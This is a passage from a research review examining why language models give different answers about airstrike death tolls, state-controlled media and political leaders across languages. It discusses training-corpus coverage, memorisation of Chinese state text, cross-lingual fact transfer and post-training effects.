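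Researchers have often had to use news archives instead. Conflict researchers commonly use LexisNexis, as Baum and Zhukov did in 2015 to study bias in international newspaper coverage of the Libyan civil war. Such an archive has two problems for testing language models, besides the missing Hebrew and Kurdish newspapers. Its contents depend on agreements with publishers, so it often lacks outlets that exist only online. It also shows what newspapers printed, while a model learns from what a crawler collected and the developer's filters kept. The difference can be large. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources in 50 languages, found 87 million different web addresses in the citations, but only 1.4 million of them also appeared in FineWeb-Edu, a training corpus of selected English educational pages. A small overlap is expected with such a corpus, but it shows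 that a page can be public, and even cited on Wikipedia, without being in a given model's training text.

Training text from open corpora would be better evidence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts the pages from state media in the English part of FineWeb, another corpus built from Common Crawl. They made up 0.4% to 0.5% of pages in crawls from 2013 to 2015 and 0.2% to 0.3% in crawls from 2019 and 2020. The count is by publisher, so these pages could include every report of a particular airstrike or none.

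Counts by event are now much easier to make, because Lazzaroni and colleagues built an index that can search the whole news archive for any string of text in a few thousandths of a second. A researcher could search for the name of a town in Hebrew and in Arabic, download the articles from the days after a strike, and keep those that give a death toll. Several features of the archive would distort the result:

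- It starts in August 2016, so it contains only later mentions of older strikes, such as those on Nuseirat in 2014 and Midyat in 2015.
- It favours outlets that publish machine-readable feeds of their articles.
- Its volume has dropped since 2023, possibly because publishers began to block the crawler. Reports of the war in Gaza may be missing for this reason.
- It keeps duplicates, so a news agency report that 200 websites reprint counts 200 times, while a developer may have deleted most of the copies before training.

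The airstrike results come from GPT-3 models, whose training data OpenAI has not published, so nobody outside the company can count the reports in it. Kandpal and colleagues faced the same problem and estimated the counts from an open corpus. This may work reasonably well, because five separately collected corpora gave very similar rankings when they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Those corpora were all in English, though, and agreement might be lower for Hebrew or Kurmanji. It would be safer to repeat the airstrike questions with a model whose training data is public.

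Comparing strikes within one language would be the most informative test, because the model's command of that language stays the same. If unequal coverage causes the denials, the strikes that Hebrew answers deny should mostly be those with the fewest Hebrew reports. The gap between Hebrew and Arabic tolls should also shrink for strikes where both presses published similar numbers of reports and gave similar tolls. If denials were just as common for strikes with hundreds of Hebrew reports as for strikes with three, a shortage of coverage could not be the cause.

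## The view that state control of the media shapes the answers

Unequal coverage can have a political cause. A government can dictate what newspapers print and stop them from printing anything else, and both policies change the text that a model learns from. The government does not need any influence over the model's developer. When an American company collects Chinese web pages for training, it collects what the Chinese authorities have written, promoted or left online.

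The main evidence is six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Five concern China, and one compares 37 countries. The researchers accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

They focus on *state-coordinated media*, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication, whichever outlet carries it. Their collection includes 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. According to earlier research by some of the same people, these articles probably follow scripts from the central authorities. Commercial newspapers printed many of them, so readers could not tell from the masthead who had written the text. The collection also includes 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that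 teaches President Xi Jinping's political doctrine and shows approved news.

### State text in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues looked for copies of this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and counted them. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the counts of sequence $k$ in two documents, the similarity of the documents is

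$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Documents with no sequence in common score 0 and identical ones score 1. If two documents are equally long and never repeat a sequence, the score is the share of sequences they have in common. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

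By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, match state-coordinated media. Pages that mention football or the weather match at about the same rate. The rate is higher for pages that name political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but this compares copies of state text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. For a fairer comparison, they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, using a collection of similar size, and found that state text was about 12 times as common.

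Even the highest rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the text about Chinese politics is propaganda. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, and many mix items on different subjects. A page can also repeat an official phrase while reporting an event accurately.

Only about 12% of the matching documents come from a known government or news site. UC San Diego's own account describes the same wording moving through newspapers, apps and reposts to ordinary web pages. Counts by publisher, such as the one that put state media at less than 1% of the English pages in FineWeb, would miss most of this text. A developer couldn't keep it out of a training corpus just by blocking government sites.

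### Phrases that models complete from memory

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's and Anthropic's training corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised state text. They used a statistical method to pick 1,000 twenty-word sequences typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. Then, with the temperature set to zero, they gave each model the first ten words of a sequence and compared its continuation with the real one.

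The researchers accepted continuations that were close to the real ending. They counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a continuation into the real ending, and divided that number by the length of the longer text. If the result was below 0.4, they counted the continuation as memorised. By this measure, five models from the two companies completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary ones.

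Official phrases were less predictable than ordinary ones, so predictability doesn't explain this result. In a sample of CulturaX, 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. Many of the ordinary phrases were legal boilerplate, such as the notice that an article represents only its author's views.

The percentages are a poor measure of how much state media the models have learned, because the researchers deliberately chose repeated phrases, which models memorise most easily. Some of these are slogans, such as one telling people to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". A model could learn that slogan from thousands of pages without ever seeing a scripted article. The researchers therefore repeated the test with thirty-word sequences and short passages chosen at random from scripted articles, and report that their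 finding held.

The researchers have since repeated the main test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports much higher memorisation rates than in the older models. Part of the increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website, only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. Without that instruction, some of them analysed the phrase in English instead of completing it.

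### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

A model can complete a slogan from memory and still criticise the government that coined it. To find out whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took the open-weight model Llama 2 13B, which had learned from very little Chinese text, and gave it continued pretraining (further training on added text). They made three versions with different added texts:

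- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without close matches to state-coordinated media

All versions then had the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and the language model GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a base model without the added text. A version whose leaning had not changed should give the more favourable answer about half the time.

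After training on 6,400 passages of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each passage was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining. The other two texts also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

Comparing the texts helps rule out other reasons why training on scripted news might change a model. Training on more Chinese text might by itself make the model more favourable to China, but the general web pages used to train another version were also in Chinese. The topics might also matter, since news articles cover summits and economic growth more than blogs do. The other state-controlled articles largely rule this out because they cover similar topics from the same years. The remaining difference probably comes from how the government words the news. The matching isn't exact,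 since the topics are as broad as "business and finance", and scripted articles may still concern different events.

Waight and colleagues illustrate the differences with the question "Is China an autocracy?", which they asked in Chinese.

| Added text | Answer after 64,000 passages |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
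| Other state-controlled news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The order is less clear for some questions. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the base model already answered that they are "to a certain extent". The version trained on general web pages gave an unqualified yes, while the one trained on other state-controlled news listed problems, such as candidates needing government approval.

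The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but the size of the change doesn't carry over to commercial models. All the text added in the scripted version was state text, while only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matches state text. The model was also trained on the added text last, and text seen later in training affects a model more than text seen earlier. The researchers give this warning in an article for the political science website Good Authority. However, CulturaX contains about 75 times as many matching documents as the experiment used, and they are concentrated among pages that discuss leaders and institutions.

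When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect on answers in Chinese. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same main conclusions.

### How the effect reached other languages

The researchers also asked the scripted version the questions about China in other languages, although all the added text was in simplified Chinese. Answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese became much more favourable to the Chinese government, and those in Korean somewhat less so. English answers shifted too, but less than the Chinese ones. Answers about other countries changed far less, so the shift was mostly specific to China.

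Waight and colleagues explain the order of the languages by how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Traditional Chinese shares the most, followed by Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, and then Korean.

In Chupilkin's audit of 112 languages, answers about the war in Ukraine were by far the most favourable to Ukraine when they were in Ukrainian. On this view, Russian state text should influence Ukrainian answers more than, say, Swedish ones, because Russian and Ukrainian share most of their letters and many words. If it does, the text that Ukrainians write must outweigh it.

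### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state text as Llama did, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked it questions such as whether particular leaders were dictators and whether institutions like the National People's Congress were a "rubber stamp". They translated each answer into the other language so that the nine research assistants who compared the pairs could not tell which answer was originally in Chinese.

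The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. The second figure is an average, and the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese version for some of those questions and the English version for others.

A larger test put 828 questions about six countries to four models and used language models to judge the answers. All four were more favourable to China in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. They were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons. To check the judges, the researchers had three assistants label a sample of the answer pairs. Correcting for the judges' errors hardly changed the results.

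Questions written for a study may differ from those people really ask, so the researchers also used 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of WildChat's political prompts, half were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30% asked for information or an opinion. State phrasing may therefore reach many readers through texts that chatbots write for users, as well as through answers to questions.

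These results confirm the prediction but don't identify the cause. The general web pages in the Llama experiment suggest that Chinese text produced without official involvement may still be more favourable to China than English text. Post-training may also lead a model to fit its answers to the likely reader, judging by the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and English answers is good evidence for state influence only when combined with the Llama experiment, which used a much smaller model.

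A gap between the answers in two languages also doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, one of the few published criticisms of the paper, argues that American national myths enter models through English text in the same way. The post offers no measurements, but it is right that English isn't neutral. Waight and colleagues use English as a point of comparison because it dominates the training text, and their method doesn't require it to be unbiased.

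### Larger models and newer models

In the test with model judges, the larger model from each company was more likely than the smaller one to favour China when asked in Chinese, even though a more capable model might be expected to reconcile what it has learned in different languages.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude Opus, 88.2% |
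| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

The percentages count how often the Chinese answer was the more favourable one, not how much more favourable it was. Suppose that the difference in favourability between the two answers varies from question to question along a bell curve with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$. The share of questions on which the Chinese answer wins is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

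where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result for Sonnet corresponds to a ratio $d/s$ of 0.49 and the result for Opus to 1.19, which is about 2.4 times as large. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the ratio grows about 1.7 times. The average gap may have widened by that much. Alternatively, it may have stayed the same while the larger models became more consistent, since smaller models make more random errors, which can hide a leaning.

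Two pairs of models are also a very small sample, and the models in each pair differ in more than size. GPT-4o, for example, is a later model than GPT-3.5, with different training text and post-training. Still, the results show that the problem doesn't automatically disappear as models grow, at least for models of that period.

The researchers repeated the tests on newer models after *Nature* had accepted the paper. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, covers nine models from five companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and also finds that every model's answers are more favourable to China in Chinese. Messing adds that the newer models tend to favour China in Chinese even more than the older ones did. Unlike the original study, the replication uses a panel of six model judges, four of which are also among the models tested, and leaves out every question that a model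 refused in either language. That removes more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results don't measure any bias in what these models refuse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a surprisingly small gap between languages. Its Chinese answer is more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already describe the Chinese legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models with one another in the same language, found it the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. A small difference between languages can therefore mean that a model has no leaning, or that it has the same strong leaning in every language. The original paper also found that the earlier DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. DeepSeek is itself subject to Chinese regulation,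 so its models' answers can't isolate the effect of state media.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media affect models in this way, other governments that control their press should benefit too. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, so most of the training text in each language probably comes from one country's media. This rule includes Turkey, Israel and Ukraine but excludes every Arabic-speaking country, as well as Russia, because so many people speak Russian elsewhere. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English, with about 134 questions per country.

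The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the local language than in English. As a possible explanation, Waight and colleagues suggest that news outlets that compete for readers print more negative news. The results were similar with other measures of press freedom, and mostly similar when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison.

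Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in a replication with newer models. That is very strong for a comparison of countries and would mean that the two share about 79% of their variation. He counts 38 countries, probably because he includes China, which *Cross-National Audit* shows only as a reference point. The models did not all answer the same set of questions, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of them and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

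The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Press freedom goes together with wealth, education and much else, and any of these could affect what people write about their government. Poor comprehension, which may explain some of Chupilkin's results, is a less likely cause here. If models were blander or more positive in languages they handle badly, their answers about foreign countries should follow the same pattern. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with questions about the United States and China. The 37 countries also include some with a free press but little text, such as Iceland and Estonia.

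Public opinion is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in a country without a free press may sincerely support the government, and a model would learn to reflect that support from their posts. But the government's control of the news may be part of the reason they support it, so the two explanations overlap.

### From opinions about leaders to facts about wars

All six studies examine how models describe governments, leaders and political systems. None of them tests what models say about how many people died in an attack or who carried it out. Those questions have correct answers, unlike whether Xi is a good leader, which is a matter of opinion.

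The results therefore apply most readily to framing. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little training text and few speakers abroad. Russia's phrase "special military operation" is a good example of consistent wording, but Russian has plenty of training text and many speakers outside Russia, which should limit the Kremlin's influence on the models.

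One state's media may also affect answers about another state's war. The more favourable answers about Russia in Chinese fit Chupilkin's finding that answers in Mandarin favour Russia more than answers in Russian do. Chinese state media could be the reason, since China's government is friendly to Russia's, but nobody has traced the effect to particular texts.

The airstrike study allows a rough test of whether state control of the media affects the death tolls that models give. Reporters Without Borders, which compiles the press freedom index that Waight and colleagues used, rates the Turkish press as much less free than the Israeli one. If state control were the main cause, the gap between Turkish and Kurmanji should be wider than the gap between Hebrew and Arabic. The two gaps were almost identical, at 33% and 34%. The margins of error are large enough to hide a true difference of 30 percentage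 points, and governments also control much of the Arabic press. Still, the figures don't support the idea that state control of the attacker's press determines the size of the gap.

Denials of an event are more likely to reveal state influence than the stories newspapers repeat or the facts they omit. GPT-3.5 told the story of the 13 dead Turkish captives in many of its evasive Turkish answers. A government would want newspapers to repeat that story, but a free press would have covered it heavily too. Turkish newspapers printed almost no death tolls, but this could be because officials suppressed them or because editors found them uninteresting.

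Live search gives governments another way to influence answers. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims more often in Mandarin than in English, and attributed the difference to the sources the chatbots rely on.

Governments may shape answers about protests most effectively by removing text, but the Llama experiment only added it. Chinese censors have deleted accounts of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 for decades, so a model trained mainly on text from mainland China would have little information about them to draw on when a user asks in simplified Chinese. That could explain why ChatGPT described the event as "a political crisis", but so could a developer's instruction to be cautious. Researchers could test the effect of censorship by training two copies of a small model on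 the same Chinese text, with and without the pages that describe a particular protest, and then asking both what happened. Oji and colleagues used this method for people and places when they deleted Persian sentences, but no one appears to have used it for an event that a government has censored.

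## The view that the model fails to match facts to events across languages

Even if every newspaper on both sides of the border reported the same 20 deaths in the shelling of Orsava, a model could still give different death tolls in the two languages. It could attach another event's number to Orsava, or fail to retrieve in one language what it learned in the other. Unequal coverage and state control would not explain these errors, which arise in the model rather than in the text it learned from.

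### Numbers from a better-known event

A question about Orsava contains a place name and a date specific to this attack, and many words that fit other attacks too, such as the army's name, "shell" and "died". If only a few pages mention Orsava, training links its name only weakly to the number 20. The other words have much stronger links to the toll of the war's most famous attack, or to a running total for the whole war. When the model has to give the number, one of those figures may be the most likely continuation.

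Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of error with general facts in English. They tested four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' training corpus is public, so they could count how many documents contain both words of a given pair. When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, the largest model, GPT-J, answered London instead of Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

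In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. The share was 95% among the rarest facts, partly because almost any plausible wrong answer will be more common than a right answer that hardly ever appears. The frequency of the wrong answers is more telling. For these facts, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared on average in 26% of the documents that mention the subject, compared with about 1% for the right answer.

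Picking the word that appears most often with the subject is usually a good strategy. When Kang and Choi limited the choice to answers of the right kind, this rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. Training therefore reinforces this strategy, which fails mainly on obscure subjects. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu found that models given further training on a few texts similarly tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them.

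None of these experiments involved casualty figures. Results for numbers may differ from those for cities and companies, because a number such as 12 appears on many pages that have nothing to do with deaths.

### Why the errors could favour one side

If the wrong tolls were random, they would largely cancel out over 50 airstrikes. They can favour one side because the best-known attack differs by language. Let $F$ be the toll of the best-known attack in a language, and $w$ the share of answers in which the model gives that toll instead of Orsava's. The average answer is then

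$$\text{average} = 20\,(1-w) + F\,w$$

Suppose that the best-known attack killed 60 people in the town's language and 30 in the army's.

| | Town's language | Army's language | Gap by the airstrike study's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll in every newspaper | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Average answer if $w$ is 30% | 32 | 23 | 33% |
| Average answer if $w$ is 10% | 24 | 21 | 13% |

With these invented numbers, confusion in 30% of answers produces a gap as large as the one Steinert and Kazenwadel measured, even though the newspapers agree completely. Both averages are higher than the true toll, which fits the inflated death tolls that GPT-3.5 gave in Arabic. The gap in this example still depends on unequal coverage, but of *other* attacks.

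People under attack write most about their own worst losses, so the best-known attack in their language could plausibly be deadlier than the best-known attack in the attacker's language. The attacker's press may write more about attacks on its own soldiers and citizens, which often kill fewer people when only one side has an air force. GPT-3.5's Turkish answers about the 13 captives are an example of such a substitution, but the researchers excluded those answers from the average tolls.

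The gap between Hebrew and Arabic might now be larger, smaller or reversed, however. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel and must be among the most-reported events in recent Hebrew text. Arabic text from the same period contains cumulative death tolls for Gaza in the tens of thousands. A model trained on both could confuse an older airstrike with either.

The 50 repeated answers for each airstrike could show whether the model sometimes confuses it with a famous attack. If so, the answers should cluster around two numbers, the toll reported in the press and the toll of the famous attack. A single cluster somewhat above the press figure would suggest a general tendency to exaggerate. The averages in the airstrike study don't show which pattern the answers follow.

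### Facts that do not cross between languages

Recall can also fail without any confusion between events. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) tested models on 6,792 factual questions in each of 17 languages. It ranked about ten possible answers to each question by the probability the model gave them, then compared the rankings in two languages, whether or not the top answer was correct.

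Let $A_j$ and $B_j$ be the $j$ highest-ranked answers in the two languages, out of $N$ possible answers. The consistency score for one question is

$$\text{consistency} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-k}}$$

With ten possible answers, the first place carries 63% of the weight. If the rankings in two languages differ only in the order of the first two answers, the score is only 37%. Two random rankings would score about 16% on average. A 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM averaged 25% across language pairs, which is not far above chance.

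Consistency was higher between languages that share many tokens. In a larger test with 53 languages, the correlation between shared tokens and consistency was 0.61 to 0.74, depending on the model and the text used to count tokens. The correlation between consistency and how closely the languages are related was only 0.28 to 0.40. Although Russian and Ukrainian are closely related, BLOOM answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian when asked where David Cameron worked. The two versions of the question had few tokens in common.

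For airstrikes, the gap between Turkish and Kurmanji was nearly equal to the gap between Hebrew and Arabic, although the margins of error are wide. If shared tokens were decisive, the Turkish-Kurmanji gap should be smaller, because both languages use Latin letters.

Qi and colleagues also edited BLOOM's parameters so that, in English, the model favoured Microsoft over Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. The false fact carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high consistency with English, but not to Hungarian and Greek, which had low consistency. The other five facts they inserted followed the same pattern. A developer who corrects a death toll in English may therefore leave the wrong figure in place in other languages.

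The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of how much knowledge carries over from English to Persian. The table shows how often the model chose the right answer from five similar options in Persian, for facts it got right in English.

| Persian text in training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Full corpus | 59.7% |
| Random sentences deleted, but none about the tested facts | 61.6% |
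| Sentences naming both subject and answer deleted | 48.9% |
| All sentences naming the subject deleted | 39.9% |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones containing the name | 35.6% |

Deleting random sentences did no harm, so the loss of the facts must have caused the drop. Compared with a model that had no Persian training, the model scored 32 points higher when trained on the full corpus and about 12 points higher when trained without any Persian sentence about the subject. Transfer from English therefore provided well under half of the improvement.

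Seeing a subject's name in Persian didn't help the model unless the text also gave facts about the subject. By analogy, frequent mentions of a village in the Hebrew press wouldn't help a model recall an airstrike there that only the Arabic press reported. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, which probably include most small villages, hardly transferred, while the transfer rate was 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions.

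### How facts spread during pretraining

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Russian and Ukrainian. They also counted the documents in its training corpus that mention both a fact's subject and its answer.

Recall depended mainly on these counts. In the final version they tested, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. The link was weaker for individual facts, where a rule based only on frequency correctly predicted whether the model would recall the fact in 60% to 84% of cases, depending on the language.

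The model got 248 facts right in Ukrainian and 209 in Arabic that the rule predicted it would get wrong because they were too rare. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. They found that the model's internal representations of these facts were more similar to their English versions than those of rare facts it got wrong. Much of the transfer happened early, and it then slowed or stopped in Arabic, Greek and Korean. Languages in Latin script kept improving for longer.

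The successes mostly concerned questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so some may be lucky guesses. A death toll is much harder to guess. To give a toll it learned in another language, the model must also connect the number to a particular place and date, which none of these tests required.

These results support the coverage explanation as much as the one in this section. Unequal coverage matters mainly because facts transfer poorly between languages, so there may be no clear answer to whether unequal coverage or poor transfer causes a given denial.

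### Where the answer goes wrong inside the model

A model processes text through layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Researchers can convert the state of a middle layer into words with a technique called the *logit lens*, which treats that layer as if it were the last. This shows roughly which answer ranks highest at each layer.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used this technique on Llama 2 and a small version of BLOOM. They describe three stages:

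1. In the early and middle layers, the model works out what kind of fact the question asks for, such as a capital city.
2. In later middle layers, the answer emerges in a form that is largely the same for all query languages. In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, it usually shows up as an English word.
3. In the last layers, the model converts the answer into the query language.

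When someone asks Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" is the leading answer in the middle layers, but the final answer is the Chinese word for Toronto. This looks like a combination of both failures, because the model doesn't carry the right answer over into Chinese and gives a more famous city instead. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on average in the errors of Llama 2 and BLOOM. When they replaced the last layers with a simple linear calculation, average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% in Llama 2 and from 43% to 52% in BLOOM. The models must therefore have already contained some of the facts they had failed to give.

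In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) place most failures earlier in the model's processing. They tested Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on 2,862 facts in six languages. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first in the middle layers but did not reach the output. In the other 78.3%, it never ranked first. At one middle layer, a word for the kind of fact in question, such as "religion", ranked first for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in the other languages, so the model often went wrong before it reached the answer.

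The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues focused on questions that the model answered correctly in English, so the right answer was likely to appear at some point during the model's processing. Lu and colleagues counted every error, probably including errors about facts that the model did not know in any language. They also raised accuracy by 19 points on average by adding two fixed adjustments to the model's internal state, one to strengthen recall and one to strengthen translation.

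For death tolls, the early failures probably matter more. Turkish, Kurmanji and Hebrew all write the number 12 with the same digits, so the last layers have little to translate. The model's harder task is to connect a village's name in one script with what it learned about the village in another. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) supports this with the finding that a model rarely gives consistent answers when it fails to match the names in a question and its answer across languages. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, also find that consistency depends on script and language family. They got the most promising improvements from training that mixes languages within a text or teaches the model which words correspond across languages.

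Researchers could apply this to the airstrikes by asking in Hebrew but writing the village's name in Arabic or Latin letters. If the model then gave a toll closer to the one in its Arabic answers, a failure to recognise the name would explain part of the gap.

### Whether better models close the gap

If these failures cause the gap, the gap should shrink as models get better at recalling and connecting facts, as it does in the Orsava example when fewer answers are confused. Measurements so far show less improvement than this would suggest.

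Qi and colleagues compared four sizes of BLOOM, all small and old models. The largest had about five times as many parameters as the smallest, and its average accuracy was 26% rather than 21%, but its consistency was only 2 percentage points higher. According to Oji and colleagues, Goldman and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models recall more facts overall but don't transfer substantially more of them between languages.

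Stronger models may be less prone to replacing obscure facts with famous ones. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could recall the identifiers of concepts in structured catalogues. When the weaker models were wrong, they tended to give identifiers that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not. Kang and Choi found that even GPT-4 was less accurate on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. These findings are compatible, because a model can make more mistakes about obscure subjects without replacing them with famous ones. Such mistakes would be less likely to favour one side. But when Steinert and Kazenwadel tried GPT-4 on a small sample of airstrikes, it still gave higher death tolls in Arabic and Kurmanji.

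Newer work still finds that knowledge transfers incompletely between languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that drawing on other languages when answering a question improved accuracy in every model tested, and made answers more consistent across languages than the accuracy gain alone would explain. This would have helped little if the models could already access all their knowledge in every query language. None of these studies tests successive generations of a commercial chatbot on the same questions about a war, so they can't show whether the gap in death tolls has narrowed since GPT-3.5.

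Even perfect recall would remove only some of the differences between languages. An airstrike has one correct toll, and a better model should get closer to it in every language, unless news reports in those languages disagree about the number. But whether a leader governs well has no single correct answer, so if Chinese and English pages judge Xi Jinping differently, a model that learns both more accurately will also reproduce their disagreement more accurately. That would fit the finding by Waight, Yang and colleagues that larger models favoured China in Chinese more often than smaller ones did. It would also explain why the three models from 2026 in Chupilkin's audit still answer so differently in Ukrainian and Russian.

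These differences are somewhat puzzling because the middle layers are shared across languages. If an opinion about a leader took the same form there in every language, as the name of a capital often does, answers in Chinese and English should be alike. Either the language of the question already affects the judgment in those layers, or the last layers change more than the wording. Wang et al. and Lu et al. traced only short factual answers, but the same technique could be used to trace a yes-or-no question such as "Is China an autocracy?" layer by layer in both languages.

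## The view that later training decides the answer

On this view, the training that follows pretraining affects answers about wars and protests more than the balance of the original training corpus does. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers. In post-training, developers decide which of those writers the chatbot should resemble and which questions it should refuse. If the model is open-weight, other people can train it further on a smaller, selected set of texts or examples. This produces a *fine-tuned model*, often for a particular language.

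### The same models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training. Three come from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, and all have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, the other country shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers inserted the names of real countries in 28 pairings and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. For pairs that include China, the score is

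$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each country's letter. A score of zero is neutral, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the names. They also asked who had acted *less* justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which most models' preferences reversed as they should.

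In English, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, which is close to even odds, and +2.91 afterwards, or about 18 to 1 for China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, towards China for Chinese models and away from it for Western ones. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so the general pattern is much less certain than the result for Qwen. After post-training, Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China.

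These are differences between models in one language. The table shows how much each model's score moved towards China when the researchers switched from English to Chinese.

| Model | Developer's country | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
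| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
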